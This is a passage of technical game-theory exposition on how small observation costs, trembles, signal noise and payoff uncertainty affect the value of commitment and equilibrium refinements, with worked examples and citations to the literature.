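In the joint-project game, a tremble eliminates (Skip, Skip) and a cost of joining preserves it. We have mostly looked at one disturbance at a time, but people who make occasional mistakes also face small costs. When trembles and costs have opposite effects, the result depends on which is larger, as in a game where one player can pay to see the other's move.

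### The leader-follower game

A leader decides whether to produce a Big or a Small quantity. A follower then decides whether to Yield most of the market to her or to Match her.

| | Follower yields | Follower matches |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses Big** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader chooses Small** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

(The leader's payoff comes first.)

The payoffs come from an example in Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995). Turocy solves that example by computer in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (2016).

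If the follower can't see the leader's choice, the leader gets 1 more from Small than from Big whatever the follower does, so Big is strictly dominated. The follower's best response to Small is Match, so (Small, Match) is the only equilibrium, and each player gets 4.

If the follower sees the leader's choice, he yields to Big, which gives him 2 instead of 1, and matches Small, which gives him 4 instead of 3. The leader gets 5 from Big and 4 from Small, so she picks Big. Her gain of 1 over the first case is the value of commitment. The follower gets only 2, so he would be better off if he couldn't see her move and she knew that he couldn't.

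### When looking is free

Now let the follower decide whether to look. Looking costs him c, and the leader doesn't know whether he will look when she chooses. If he looks, subgame perfection requires him to yield to Big and match Small. He has three sensible plans:

| Follower's plan | His payoff if the leader chose Big | His payoff if she chose Small |
|---|---|---|
| Look and respond | 2 − c | 4 − c |
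| Yield without looking | 2 | 3 |
| Match without looking | 1 | 4 |

At c = 0, looking and responding weakly dominates both other plans. If the follower uses it, the leader can secure 5 by choosing Big.

In another equilibrium, the leader chooses Small and the follower matches without looking. He is certain that she chose Small, so he would learn nothing by looking and is indifferent between looking and not looking. This equilibrium is also subgame perfect, because the follower decides whether to look before he knows her move, so no subgame begins at that decision. However, the follower's plan is weakly dominated, so the equilibrium is not trembling-hand perfect. In the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, the leader chooses Big and the follower looks.

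### When looking costs something

Suppose c is above 0 and nobody randomises. In equilibrium, the follower then knows the leader's choice, so he won't pay to see it. Since he doesn't look, her choice can't influence his, so she chooses Small and he matches. The only pure equilibrium is therefore Small, no look, Match, and the leader gets 4. This holds whether the cost is one millionth or 1.

The equilibrium is also strict. The follower gets 4 by matching blindly, 4 − c by looking and 3 by yielding blindly, while the leader would get 3 from Big. So a cost turns an equilibrium that any tremble would eliminate into one that passes every test for strict equilibria, and it removes the equilibrium that trembles select.

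Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied leader-follower (Stackelberg) games with finitely many actions, in which the follower must pay to see the leader's move. He proved that commitment has no value in any pure equilibrium, however small the cost, but that randomising can restore its value if the cost is low enough.

### The two mixed equilibria

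Let b be the probability that the leader chooses Big. The follower's expected payoffs are

- 4 − 2b − c from looking and responding,
- 3 − b from yielding without looking, and
- 4 − 3b from matching without looking.

Looking is better than matching blindly if b > c, and better than yielding blindly if b < 1 − c. So if c is below one half, the follower should match blindly when b < c, look when c < b < 1 − c, and yield blindly when b > 1 − c. He should look only if he is unsure enough about what he would see.

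Let l be the probability that he looks. If he looks, the leader gets 1 more from Big than from Small. If he doesn't, she gets 1 less, whether he yields or matches. Her expected gain from choosing Big over Small is l − (1 − l) = 2l − 1, so she is indifferent only if he looks half the time.

If he looks half the time, he must be indifferent between looking and a blind plan, so b must be c or 1 − c. This gives two mixed equilibria:

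| | Leader chooses Big with probability | Follower | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High commitment | 1 − c | Looks half the time, otherwise yields | 5 | 2 + c |
| Low commitment | c | Looks half the time, otherwise matches | 4 | 4 − 3c |

With c = 0.01, the high-commitment equilibrium leads to Big and Yield 99% of the time, and the leader gets the full 5 that she would get if looking were free. The low-commitment equilibrium leads to Small and Match 99% of the time. If c is above one half, looking is never worthwhile, even when b is one half, and only the pure equilibrium remains.

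In the high-commitment equilibrium, a look is worth 0.01 to the follower because the leader has a 1% chance of choosing Small. The leader is indifferent between her two actions, like the players in Matching Pennies, and doesn't choose Small to give the follower a reason to look. Harsanyi's defence of mixed equilibria applies here too.

The low-commitment equilibrium is less plausible because small changes in behaviour push the players away from it. If the leader chooses Big with probability slightly above c, the follower wants to look, and once he looks more than half the time, she wants to choose Big every time. If the probability is slightly below c, he stops looking and she always chooses Small. Near the high-commitment equilibrium, the players' behaviour cycles instead. If the leader chooses Big too often, the follower stops looking. She then switches to Small, which makes him look again,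 and she goes back to Big.

### Adding a tremble

Suppose the leader also makes mistakes, doing the opposite of what she intends with probability h. Without looking, the follower plans to match if she intends Small and to yield if she intends Big. Either plan is wrong with probability h, and a wrong response lowers his payoff by 1. Looking therefore gains him h on average and costs him c, so he looks if h is above c.

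Suppose c = 0.01 and h = 0.02. Whatever the leader intends, the probability of Big is between 2% and 98%, and the follower prefers to look whenever that probability is between 1% and 99%. In the only equilibrium, therefore, he always looks and the leader intends Big. The leader's average payoff is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 4 = 4.98. The follower gets 2.03, compared with 2.02 if he yielded without looking.

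With the same cost and h = 0.005, the pure equilibrium with Small comes back. If the leader intends Small, the follower gets 3.985 from matching without looking and 3.98 from looking, so he doesn't look. Always intending Big is not an equilibrium, because he would yield without looking and she would then rather intend Small. The two mixed equilibria also exist, with her intentions adjusted slightly so that she actually chooses Big with probability 0.99 or 0.01.

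| Cost c | Tremble h | Equilibria without randomising | Leader's payoff | Mixed equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | Big, look | 4.98 | None |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | Big, look | 4.98 | None |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | Small, no look, Match | 3.995 | Two |
| 0.01 | 0 | Small, no look, Match | 4 | Two |

Trembles alone select Big, and costs alone select Small if we consider only pure equilibria. Letting both shrink to zero doesn't determine which outcome is selected. If h is always twice c, the follower looks however small both become, and if h is always half of c, he never looks in the pure equilibrium. Both sequences approach the same game, with free looks and no mistakes. An analyst who wants to predict one of the two outcomes must say which disturbance is smaller.

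Whether the follower looks depends on how the cost of looking compares with the probability that the leader trembles, multiplied by the follower's loss from a wrong response. In this game the loss is 1, so we can compare the cost with the probability directly. If the loss were 100, a cost of 0.01 would deter the follower from looking only if the leader made a mistake less than once in ten thousand times.

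The pure equilibria also depend on which mistakes she makes. Let h₁ be the probability that she chooses Big when she intends Small, and h₂ the probability that she chooses Small when she intends Big. The pure equilibrium with Small disappears if h₁ is above c, because the follower then checks for Big. But Big is a pure equilibrium only if h₂ is above c, since otherwise he doesn't check for Small.

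- If only h₁ is above c, there is no pure equilibrium. The high-commitment mixed equilibrium is the only one left, and the leader gets 5.
- If only h₂ is above c, both pure equilibria exist, along with the low-commitment mixed one.

Mistakes by the follower matter much less. The leader's choice depends on whether he looks more than half the time, so if he intends to look always or never, a few slips won't change it.

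### When the look is free but unreliable

Várdy's work followed a similar result by Bagwell about noise. In Bagwell's game, the follower always gets a free signal of the leader's move, but it is wrong with a small probability ε. If he is certain that she chose Big, he treats a signal of Small as an error and yields anyway. She can then choose Small and get 6, so she does not choose Big in any pure equilibrium. If he is certain that she chose Small, he ignores the signal too, and Small is her best choice. The only pure equilibrium is again (Small, Match).

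Bagwell proved that, for a general class of games, the pure equilibrium outcomes when the follower sees the leader's move with noise are the same as those of the simultaneous-move game. The theorem assumes that the follower has a single best response to each move and that every signal is possible after every move. Under the second assumption, no signal is off-path, so the follower can't interpret a surprising signal as a change in the leader's plan.

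Noise and cost have the same effect on the follower in this example. If he follows the signal, he responds wrongly with probability ε and loses 1 when he does, so his average payoff is 4 − 2b − ε. He gets the same from looking when it costs ε. The mixed equilibria therefore have b = ε and b = 1 − ε.

A wrong signal also changes the leader's payoff. If the follower follows his signal, she gets 5 − 2ε from Big and 4 + 2ε from Small, so she is indifferent when he follows it with probability 1/(2 − 4ε). *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) gives the same formula for a similar game, which it tests in the laboratory. A probability can't be above 1, so the mixed equilibria need ε to be at most one quarter. Turocy's calculations give the same limit, with a high-commitment equilibrium as long as the signal is at least 75% accurate. At 99% accuracy, the follower follows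 the signal about 51% of the time in that equilibrium and the leader gets 4.99.

Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that his conclusion depends on ignoring mixed equilibria. They showed that when the noise is small, the game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the commitment outcome, and they proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks this equilibrium. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the reply to games with many players. They showed that for almost all payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with small noise.

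Theories of learning give less support to commitment. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, used different payoffs with the same structure to study large groups of players who gradually move towards strategies that do better. Under one common rule, play near the high-commitment equilibrium keeps circling it and never settles. Play that starts near the pure equilibrium converges to it, and the range of starting points that lead there doesn't vanish as the noise goes to zero. In finite groups with rare random changes of strategy, play almost always ends up at the pure equilibrium if each group has more than 1/ε members, where ε is the signal's error rate (100 members for a 1% error rate). Only one of the processes they studied always leads to commitment, and it requires players to know how the whole population is currently playing.

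### Noise and mistakes together

Adolph (1996) added trembles to Bagwell's game in *Commitment, Trembling Hand Imperfection and Observability in Games*. Two later papers summarise the result differently. Oechssler and Schlag write that commitment is restored if players also make mistakes, while Huck and Müller write that the pure equilibrium approaches the simultaneous-move outcome if the noise is small relative to the trembles.

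We can check this with Bayes' rule. Suppose the leader intends Small, chooses Big by mistake with probability h, and the follower sees a signal of Big. The probability that she really chose Big is

h(1 − ε) / [h(1 − ε) + (1 − h)ε].

The follower should yield if this probability is above one half, which happens when h is above ε. With ε = 0.01, the probability is about 67% if h = 0.02 and about 33% if h = 0.005. The same condition applies to a signal of Small when the leader intends Big. So if mistakes are more common than false signals, the follower always trusts the signal, and the leader chooses Big. In this game, commitment returns when the noise is small relative to the trembles, which agrees with Oechssler and Schlag's summary.

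In *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, Kim argues that perfect Bayesian equilibrium is too strict about rare events, because it requires players to use Bayes' rule even after an event with probability 0.0001. Kim would apply the rule only if the signal was reasonably likely given the equilibrium move. A follower who expects Big and sees a signal of Small could then conclude that the leader deviated, and match that move. This would deter the leader from choosing Small, so the commitment outcome becomes an equilibrium.

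But if the leader always chooses Big, every signal of Small is false, and the follower loses 1 each time he matches. He could do better by ignoring the signal. Matching makes sense if real deviations are more common than false signals, and then we can model the deviations as trembles and keep Bayes' rule. Kim's condition is also weaker than the usual one, so it adds the commitment outcome without removing (Small, Match).

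### When the leader can choose any quantity

The mixed equilibria depend on the leader having only a few actions. Suppose she and the follower can each produce any quantity at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the follower sees her quantity q before choosing, his best response is (12 − q)/2. She then produces 6 and he produces 3, so she earns 18 and he earns 9.

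Now let him pay c to look. Suppose he looks with probability p and otherwise produces some fixed quantity z. The leader's expected profit is

p × q(12 − q)/2 + (1 − p) × q(12 − z − q).

Each part of the leader's payoff is a curve that bends downwards everywhere, so their sum has a single peak. She has exactly one best quantity and never randomises. The follower can work out what it is, so he doesn't look, and both produce 4. If she could choose only Big or Small, she could be indifferent between them, but here some quantity in between is better than either.

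In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) mainly study contests such as lobbying, where two players spend effort to win a prize and each one's chance of winning depends on both efforts. They show that under standard assumptions any observation cost destroys the value of commitment in every subgame perfect equilibrium. The same is true if the players choose when to move, and if a player who waits can see for free that the rival has acted but must pay to learn how much effort the rival made. In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), they extend the result to other standard games, including price competition between firms with different products. They also report that commitment regains its value if players are only boundedly rational.

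The result is stronger than the one for two actions, because no mixed equilibrium preserves commitment. But it is just as sensitive to mistakes. Suppose the leader's actual output varies randomly around the quantity she intends, with standard deviation s. Looking lets the follower adjust to the actual quantity, which raises his expected profit by s²/4. He always looks and she aims for 6 if s²/4 is above c, but he never looks and she aims for 4 if it is below c.

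The gain from looking depends on the square of s because a slightly wrong quantity reduces the follower's payoff very little. A look is worth 0.01 when s = 0.2 and 0.0025 when s = 0.1. Halving the size of these errors divides the value of looking by four, whereas halving the chance of a mistake in the game with two actions only halved it. A small cost of looking therefore exceeds the value of looking more easily when the errors in quantity are small than when mistakes are large but rare.

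### Contests and tournaments

Morgan and Várdy found that commitment keeps its full value in a tournament if the observation cost is small enough. In a tournament, each player's result is effort plus luck, and the better result wins. The follower can pay to see the leader's result but not her effort. For example, a long jumper sees how far a rival jumped. Even if he knows exactly how hard she tried, he doesn't know how lucky she was, so her result is worth paying to see. In a lobbying contest, by contrast, a group might learn how much a rival group spent, but not how persuasive the lobbying was until the legislature votes. If it has already predicted the spending, it learns nothing by paying to see it.

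Luck plays the same role here as the leader's trembles. Its size stays fixed as the cost of observing shrinks, so the cost eventually becomes smaller than the luck. Morgan and Várdy note that the distinction between contests and tournaments matters little when observation is free.

Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, drops the assumption that the follower must buy either a perfect view or none. The follower instead chooses how precise a signal to buy, and perfect precision is infinitely expensive. If the leader is the favourite, there is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which she randomises and earns more than she would if the follower could see her effort for free. Pelosse attributes the difference from Morgan and Várdy's result to the finer choice of signals. He also interprets randomising as the leader letting a trusted third party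 choose her effort, which would protect her from the temptation to switch to a single best effort.

### When does commitment keep its value?

In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) explain these results with one condition. If the follower can choose whether to look at the leader's move or whether to use what he sees, commitment has value only if the information has value to him. In a pure equilibrium where he knows the leader's preferences, the information has no value to him because he already knows her move.

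The condition doesn't apply if the follower can't avoid seeing the leader's move. Suppose he sees it with probability p, and she doesn't know whether he has. In the game with Big and Small, her gain from Big is 2p − 1, so she chooses Big whenever p is above one half. In equilibrium he would yield even without seeing the move, so seeing it is worth nothing to him, but she still gets 5. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, which has different payoffs, the leader commits fully if p is at least three quarters, doesn't commit if p is at most two thirds, and randomises in between.

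Private information can also make looking worthwhile. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) studies a noisy game in which the leader knows something that affects only her own payoff, such as her costs. Different types of leader choose different actions, so the follower can't predict her move even if he knows her strategy. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer expect private information to help in the same way when observation is costly.

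In the game with Big and Small, suppose a fraction t of leaders always choose Big, perhaps because their costs are low, and the others have the usual payoffs. If t is above c, the follower would look even if all the other leaders chose Small, so those leaders would rather choose Big. But if everyone chose Big, he would stop looking. In the only equilibrium, leaders choose Big with an overall probability of 1 − c, the follower looks half the time and otherwise yields, and an ordinary leader gets 5. With c = 0.01, t = 2% is enough for this result.

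Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude that commitment is unlikely to lose its value in practice, because followers are never completely certain about a leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. This is a good reason to doubt the pure equilibrium when looking costs almost nothing. However, uncertainty only makes looking worth something, and the follower looks only if it is worth more than it costs. If 0.5% of leaders always choose Big and a look costs 0.01, the follower is uncertain, but the equilibrium in which ordinary leaders choose Small and he doesn't look survives.

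## Deciding which small costs to consider when payoffs are uncertain

An analyst can easily test an equilibrium with a small cost when she and the players know which action has the cost. In practice, she rarely knows payoffs exactly, and the players may not know each other's. This matters in the entry game, where a tiny cost on Fight leads the entrant to enter, while a tiny cost on Accommodate leads it to stay out.

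Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that an analyst without complete faith in her model should hesitate to reject an equilibrium that she can reject in the model but not in some games arbitrarily close to it. Which equilibria she can reject under this rule depends on which games count as close, and most of the disagreement is about which games should count.

### Near-strict equilibria

A strict equilibrium passes all the standard refinements, so Fudenberg and colleagues use strictness as their benchmark. They call an equilibrium near strict if it is the limit of strict equilibria in a sequence of games that approach the original game.

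Suppose the analyst may change any entry in the payoff table. Then every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises is near strict:

- Let s* be such an equilibrium. Add a bonus δ > 0 to each player's payoff at s* and change nothing else.
- A player who sticks to s* now gets her old payoff plus δ.
- If she alone switches, she gets no bonus, and her payoff is at most her old payoff at s*, because s* was an equilibrium.
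- She therefore loses at least δ by switching, so s* is strict. This holds for every δ, and as δ goes to zero the game approaches the original.

The converse is also true. A limit of strict equilibria is an equilibrium, and nobody randomises in it because nobody randomises in a strict equilibrium.

In the entry game where a price war costs the incumbent c, subgame perfection rules out (Out, Fight). The bonus makes (Out, Fight) a strict equilibrium, because when the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 + δ from planning to fight and 2 from planning to accommodate. But the bonus rewards the incumbent for a plan it never carries out. Fudenberg and colleagues find the result unsurprising for this reason, and then consider only changes that respect the order of moves.

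If payoffs can change only at the end points of the game, and everyone knows the new payoffs, (Out, Fight) is not near strict, because the incumbent's two plans still tie when the entrant stays out. However, this version of the test also rejects some sensible equilibria. If the entrant would lose money by entering, whatever the incumbent did, staying out would clearly be right, but the incumbent's two plans would still tie.

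### When only the entrant knows the payoffs

Fudenberg and colleagues then let the players themselves be uncertain about payoffs. They define an elaboration of a game, in which chance first picks one of several versions. All versions have the same moves in the same order, but the payoffs can differ, and each player may learn something about which version she is in. Elaborations approach the original game if the probability of a version with nearly the original payoffs goes to one, while the number of versions and the size of the payoffs stay bounded. Without a bound on payoffs, a version with probability ε and a payoff of 1/ε would add 1 to a player's expected payoff, however small ε was.

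The entry game with a cost on Fight could have two versions:

| | Usual case (probability 1 − ε) | Unusual case (probability ε) |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **In, then Fight** | −1, 1 − c | 1, 1 |
| **In, then Accommodate** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Only the entrant knows which case it is. In the unusual case, perhaps the entrant has a new technology that makes it profitable even in a price war, and an incumbent that doesn't cut its prices loses its customers.

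In one equilibrium, the entrant plays In only in the unusual case and the incumbent plays Fight. The incumbent therefore faces entry only in the unusual case, where fighting gives it 1 and accommodating gives it 0. The entrant would get −1 from entering in the usual case. Each firm would lose by changing its plan, so the equilibrium is strict for every ε above 0. As ε goes to zero, the firms' behaviour approaches (Out, Fight), which is therefore near strict in this wider sense.

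This does not make (Out, Fight) the only reasonable prediction. Suppose that after entry the incumbent believes the case is unusual with probability r. It gets 1 − (1 − r)c from fighting and 1 − r from accommodating, so it fights when r is above c/(1 + c), which is just under 1% when c = 0.01. If ε is 0.1%, there is also an equilibrium in which the entrant always enters and the incumbent accommodates, because entry then leaves r at 0.1%. If ε is 2%, the incumbent fights even if every entrant comes in, and the threat succeeds in the only equilibrium. The threat is therefore possible when ε is small compared with c, and becomes certain once ε is larger.

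Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the same kind of doubt can support every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In their construction, each player has a small probability of being "crazy", meaning that her payoffs commit her to one of her strategies, which could be any of them. When a sane player faces a crazy opponent, the sane player's payoffs make her equilibrium strategy best. A sane player who sees an unexpected move therefore concludes that an opponent is crazy and keeps following her equilibrium strategy.

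### When players know their own payoffs best

The threat in the entry game returns only because the entrant knows something about the incumbent's payoffs that the incumbent doesn't. Fudenberg and colleagues accept that readers may find this too permissive. They also study payoff uncertainty in which each player has private information only about her own payoffs. The incumbent then knows that fighting has an action cost of c, whatever it learns about the entrant, so it accommodates and the threat fails.

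This restriction still leaves some equilibria that are not subgame perfect, such as stopping at once in Reny's game. There, player 1 stops because player 2 would take continuing as a sign that player 1 is irrational and would leave both with nothing at the end. Private information about payoffs has the same effect if there is a small probability that player 1 really wants that outcome most. (A small chance that player 2 always continues makes this equilibrium strict.)

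The two games differ in what happens after the surprise. The entrant has no later move, so its payoffs don't matter to the incumbent unless they are related to the incumbent's own. In the other game, player 2 has to predict what player 1 will do next, so player 1's payoffs matter.

| Possible differences from the model | (Skip, Skip), free joining | (Out, Fight), cost on Fight | Stopping at once in Reny's game |
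|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different payoffs at the end points, known to everyone | Near strict | Not near strict | Not near strict |
| A small chance that a player has very different payoffs, known only to her | Near strict | Not near strict | Near strict |
| The same, but others may know more about her payoffs than she does | Near strict | Near strict | Near strict |

The second and third rows also allow the changes in the first. (Skip, Skip) is near strict in every row because a tiny bonus for both players when both skip makes it strict. Fudenberg and colleagues use the same game to show that near-strict equilibria need not be trembling-hand perfect.

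If players' private information is related, even more equilibria are near strict. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that two players might have gone to the same school or learned game theory from similar teachers. A third player who sees one of them make an unexpected move could then suspect that the other will also act unusually and that their choices will match. That suspicion can be a reason to avoid a game she would play if the two chose independently.

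### One round of weak dominance

Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, drop the equilibrium assumption that players' expectations about each other are correct, and ask what follows from rationality alone. If players have no doubts about payoffs, there is a case for repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies, including those that become weakly dominated after earlier deletions. They show that if players have small doubts, only one round of this deletion is justified, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies.

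To delete her weakly dominated strategies in the first round, a player needs to know only her own payoffs. If she thinks her opponents might do anything, a weakly dominated strategy is never her best choice. To delete more in a second round, she would have to be sure that her opponents won't use the strategies deleted for them in the first. A small chance that an opponent has unusual payoffs and uses one of those strategies can break a tie, though it can't reverse a strict preference.

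In the entry game with a cost on Fight, the first round deletes the plan to fight. Out is then strictly worse than In, so only (In, Accommodate) remains. In the joint-project game, the first round deletes Skip.

The two procedures give different results when firms compete on price in whole cents. Repeated deletion of weakly dominated prices leaves only 1.01, while Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure leaves both 1.01 and 1.02. Its first round removes prices at or below the firms' cost of 1.00 and prices above the buyer's limit of 2.00. A firm that charges 1.01 is then sure to make some profit. The highest remaining price is strictly worse than usually charging one cent less and occasionally charging 1.01, so it is removed too, and the same argument removes every price down to and including 1.03. The price of 1.02 remains because, against a rival that charges 1.02, it earns 0.01, the same as 1.01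 does.

A small doubt about the rival's costs explains why 1.02 survives. The rival might have higher costs and charge 1.03 or more, in which case a price of 1.02 earns 0.02 and 1.01 earns only 0.01. If the rival charges 1.01, a firm loses 0.005 by charging 1.02 instead of matching it. Charging 1.02 is therefore better if the rival is more than half as likely to charge 1.03 or more as to charge 1.01.

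Others defend the full procedure. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (De Vito 2025) studies players who rule nothing out but have a theory of how their opponents reason. As long as the evidence permits, they consider every strategy that fits the theory infinitely more likely than any that doesn't, which leads to repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. In the example, a firm would think a rival price of 1.01 infinitely more likely than 1.03, and would charge 1.01. The choice between the two procedures therefore depends on whether a firm should worry more about a rival with unusual costs or a rival that reasons one step further.

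Dekel and Fudenberg's result assumes that ordinary players have exactly the payoffs in the model. If those payoffs may also be slightly wrong, more strategies survive, including Skip in the joint-project game, since joining might have a tiny cost. If opponents may know more about a player's payoffs than she does, even the first round of removing weakly dominated strategies is no longer justified.

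Their procedure also allows cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with three rounds, although in every Nash equilibrium the suspects inform on each other in every round. Suppose there is a small probability that player 1 is an unusual kind of person who stays quiet in the first two rounds, and also in the third if player 2 was quiet in the second. If player 1 is quiet in the first round, player 2 may think that she is this kind of person and stay quiet in the second. An ordinary player 1 may expect this and stay quiet in the first round, so that she can inform in the second while player 2 stays quiet. Each choice is reasonable given what the player expects, but the expectations cannot both be right, because if ordinary players stayed quiet in the first round, doing so would no longer be a sign of the unusual kind.

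### Surviving every small doubt

The rule of Fudenberg and colleagues is lenient because an equilibrium passes if the analyst can construct one kind of doubt about the payoffs that supports it. Kajii and Morris instead call an equilibrium robust if every game in which the payoffs are almost always the original ones has an equilibrium with similar behaviour. A strict equilibrium can fail this test, as (Skip, Skip) does when joining has a small cost.

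To see how a tiny doubt eliminates it, suppose joining costs 0.01 and there are five possible situations, numbered 0 to 4, each 50 times as likely as the one before. The payoffs are the usual ones except in situation 0, where player 1 enjoys the project so much that she joins whatever she expects player 2 to do. The probability of situation 0 is less than one in six million. Player 1 can't tell situation 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Player 2 can't tell 0 from 1, or 2 from 3.

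1. In situations 0 and 1, player 2 thinks that situation 0 has a probability of 1/51, or about 2%. Player 1 joins in situation 0, and a 2% chance of a partner is worth more than the cost of 0.01, so player 2 joins.
2. In situations 1 and 2, player 1 gives situation 1 a probability of 1/51. Player 2 joins there, so player 1 joins.
3. In situations 2 and 3, player 2 joins for the same reason, and so does player 1 in situations 3 and 4.
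4. In situation 4, player 2 knows the situation and knows that player 1 will join, so she joins.

Everyone joins in every situation. By adding more situations, we can make situation 0 as unlikely as we like.

The same trick doesn't work against (Join, Join), which has a belief threshold of 99%. In a chain that starts with a player 1 who always skips, each situation would have to be at least 99 times less likely than the one before. The situation where player 1 always skips would then be by far the most likely, so the doubt would no longer be small.

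The chain works because it undermines common knowledge. An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In situation 4 both players know that the payoffs are the usual ones, but player 1 thinks that player 2 may be unsure whether player 1 knows what player 2 will do, and a chain of such doubts leads back to situation 0. Kajii and Morris (2020) report in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs* that strict equilibria survive every kind of small doubt that leaves the payoffs approximately common knowledge, including all cases in which the number of situations stays fixed as the doubt shrinks. They also report that if the players' private information is independent, the equilibria that survive every small doubt are exactly the strictly perfect ones, which survive every small tremble.

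An equilibrium is robust if it is the game's only correlated equilibrium, meaning that no other equilibrium appears even if the players can base their choices on related private signals. The coin-tossing equilibrium of Matching Pennies is robust for this reason, although neither player has a strict reason to follow it. Many games have no robust equilibrium, including some whose only Nash equilibrium is strict.

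### What an analyst can learn about beliefs

Kajii and Morris require unusual payoffs to be unlikely before the players learn anything. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, argue that in many situations there is no such earlier stage. Players have beliefs about the payoffs, beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on. An analyst could learn at most the first few levels of these beliefs, and only approximately, so Weinstein and Yildiz treat two players as similar if their beliefs nearly agree up to some high level.

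They ask which actions are rationalizable. Roughly, an action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what others will do, where the others' actions can be justified in the same way. In the joint-project game with a cost of joining between 0 and 1, both Join and Skip are rationalizable, because a player may join if she expects her partner to join and skip if she expects her partner to skip.

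Weinstein and Yildiz prove that for any rationalizable action, a tiny change in a player's beliefs can make it her only rationalizable action. They illustrate this with a version of a story that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, using the payoffs of the joint-project game with a joining cost of 0.6. Half the time the cost is instead 1.4, so joining is never worthwhile, and player 1 knows which cost applies. If it is 0.6, a computer sends player 2 a message, and each message that arrives triggers an automatic reply. Each message has a one-half chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

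If player 2 receives nothing, either the cost is 1.4, which had probability 1/2, or it is 0.6 and the first message got lost, which had probability 1/4. Player 2 therefore thinks that the cost is 1.4 with probability 2/3 and that player 1 joins with probability at most 1/3. This is too low to justify joining even at a cost of 0.6, so player 2 skips. If player 1 has sent a message and received no reply, there is a 2/3 probability that her message got lost, in which case player 2 skips. So player 1 skips too, and the same reasoning applies after any number of messages. After a hundred messages, both players know that the cost is 0.6, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, but both must still skip.

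If we replace the cost of 1.4 with a reward of 0.2 for joining, then everyone must join, by the same reasoning. An analyst who knew the first fifty levels of the players' beliefs therefore couldn't tell whether they were certain to join or certain to skip. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a refinement's prediction is robust in their sense only if it already holds for every rationalizable strategy.

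Weinstein and Yildiz's result differs from Kajii and Morris's because the usual payoffs in the story have an initial probability of only one half. If that probability has to be close to one, there are nearby games in which everyone must skip at a cost of 0.6, but none in which everyone must join. Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem applies directly to games in which everyone moves once, simultaneously. For games with several moves, they need to add trembles.

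### Independent random shocks

Another approach is to give every player random payoff shocks, as Harsanyi did in his defence of mixed equilibria, rather than choosing the payoff uncertainty to suit a particular equilibrium. An equilibrium is purifiable if it is the limit of equilibria with small private shocks of this kind. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) applies the idea to games with several moves by adding an independent random shock to each player's payoff at every end point. The shocks are usually tiny but occasionally large enough to make a player choose any action, so every decision point is sometimes reached and no belief is off-path.

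When players see all earlier moves, payoffs have no special ties, and nobody moves more than once in any course of play, the backward-induction equilibrium is the only purifiable one. It is also strongly purifiable, meaning that it survives every sequence of small payoff shocks.

The answer is less clear if a player moves more than once. In the centipede game, two players take turns to either end the game or pass, and the total payoff grows each time someone passes. Under backward induction, the first player ends the game at once. If she passes instead, a large shock may be the reason, so her opponent can't be confident that she will follow backward induction later. Some purifiable equilibria are therefore not subgame perfect, although in all of them the first player ends the game at once. If each player's shocks also have the same distribution at every end point, only the backward-induction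 equilibrium is purifiable.

These results don't cover the entry game with equal payoffs after entry, because it has a tie, but we can work out the effect of identically distributed shocks. The incumbent compares two payoffs of 1, each with its own shock, so it fights half the time. The entrant's expected payoff from In is then 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, the same as from Out. If the shocks are symmetric around zero, the entrant enters half the time. Identically distributed shocks therefore support neither (Out, Fight) nor (In, Accommodate).

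A known cost upsets this balance only if it is large compared with the shocks. Suppose fighting costs 0.01 and each shock is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The incumbent still fights about 47% of the time, and the entrant enters about 68% of the time. If the shocks shrink toward zero while the cost stays at 0.01, the incumbent almost always accommodates and the entrant almost always enters.

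Random shocks don't replace restrictions on beliefs in signalling games. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe find that shocks with the same distribution can't justify forward induction, which means interpreting an unexpected move as a deliberate attempt to gain something. In the silent equilibrium of the warning game, the receiver ignores warnings, so a warning costs every sender c and gains her nothing. Shocks with the same distribution then make senders in danger and senders in safety about equally likely to warn. The receiver's estimate of the probability of danger stays at about 0.1, and he is right to ignore the warning. The intuitive criterion does reject this equilibrium, because it assumes that anyone who warns is trying to benefit.

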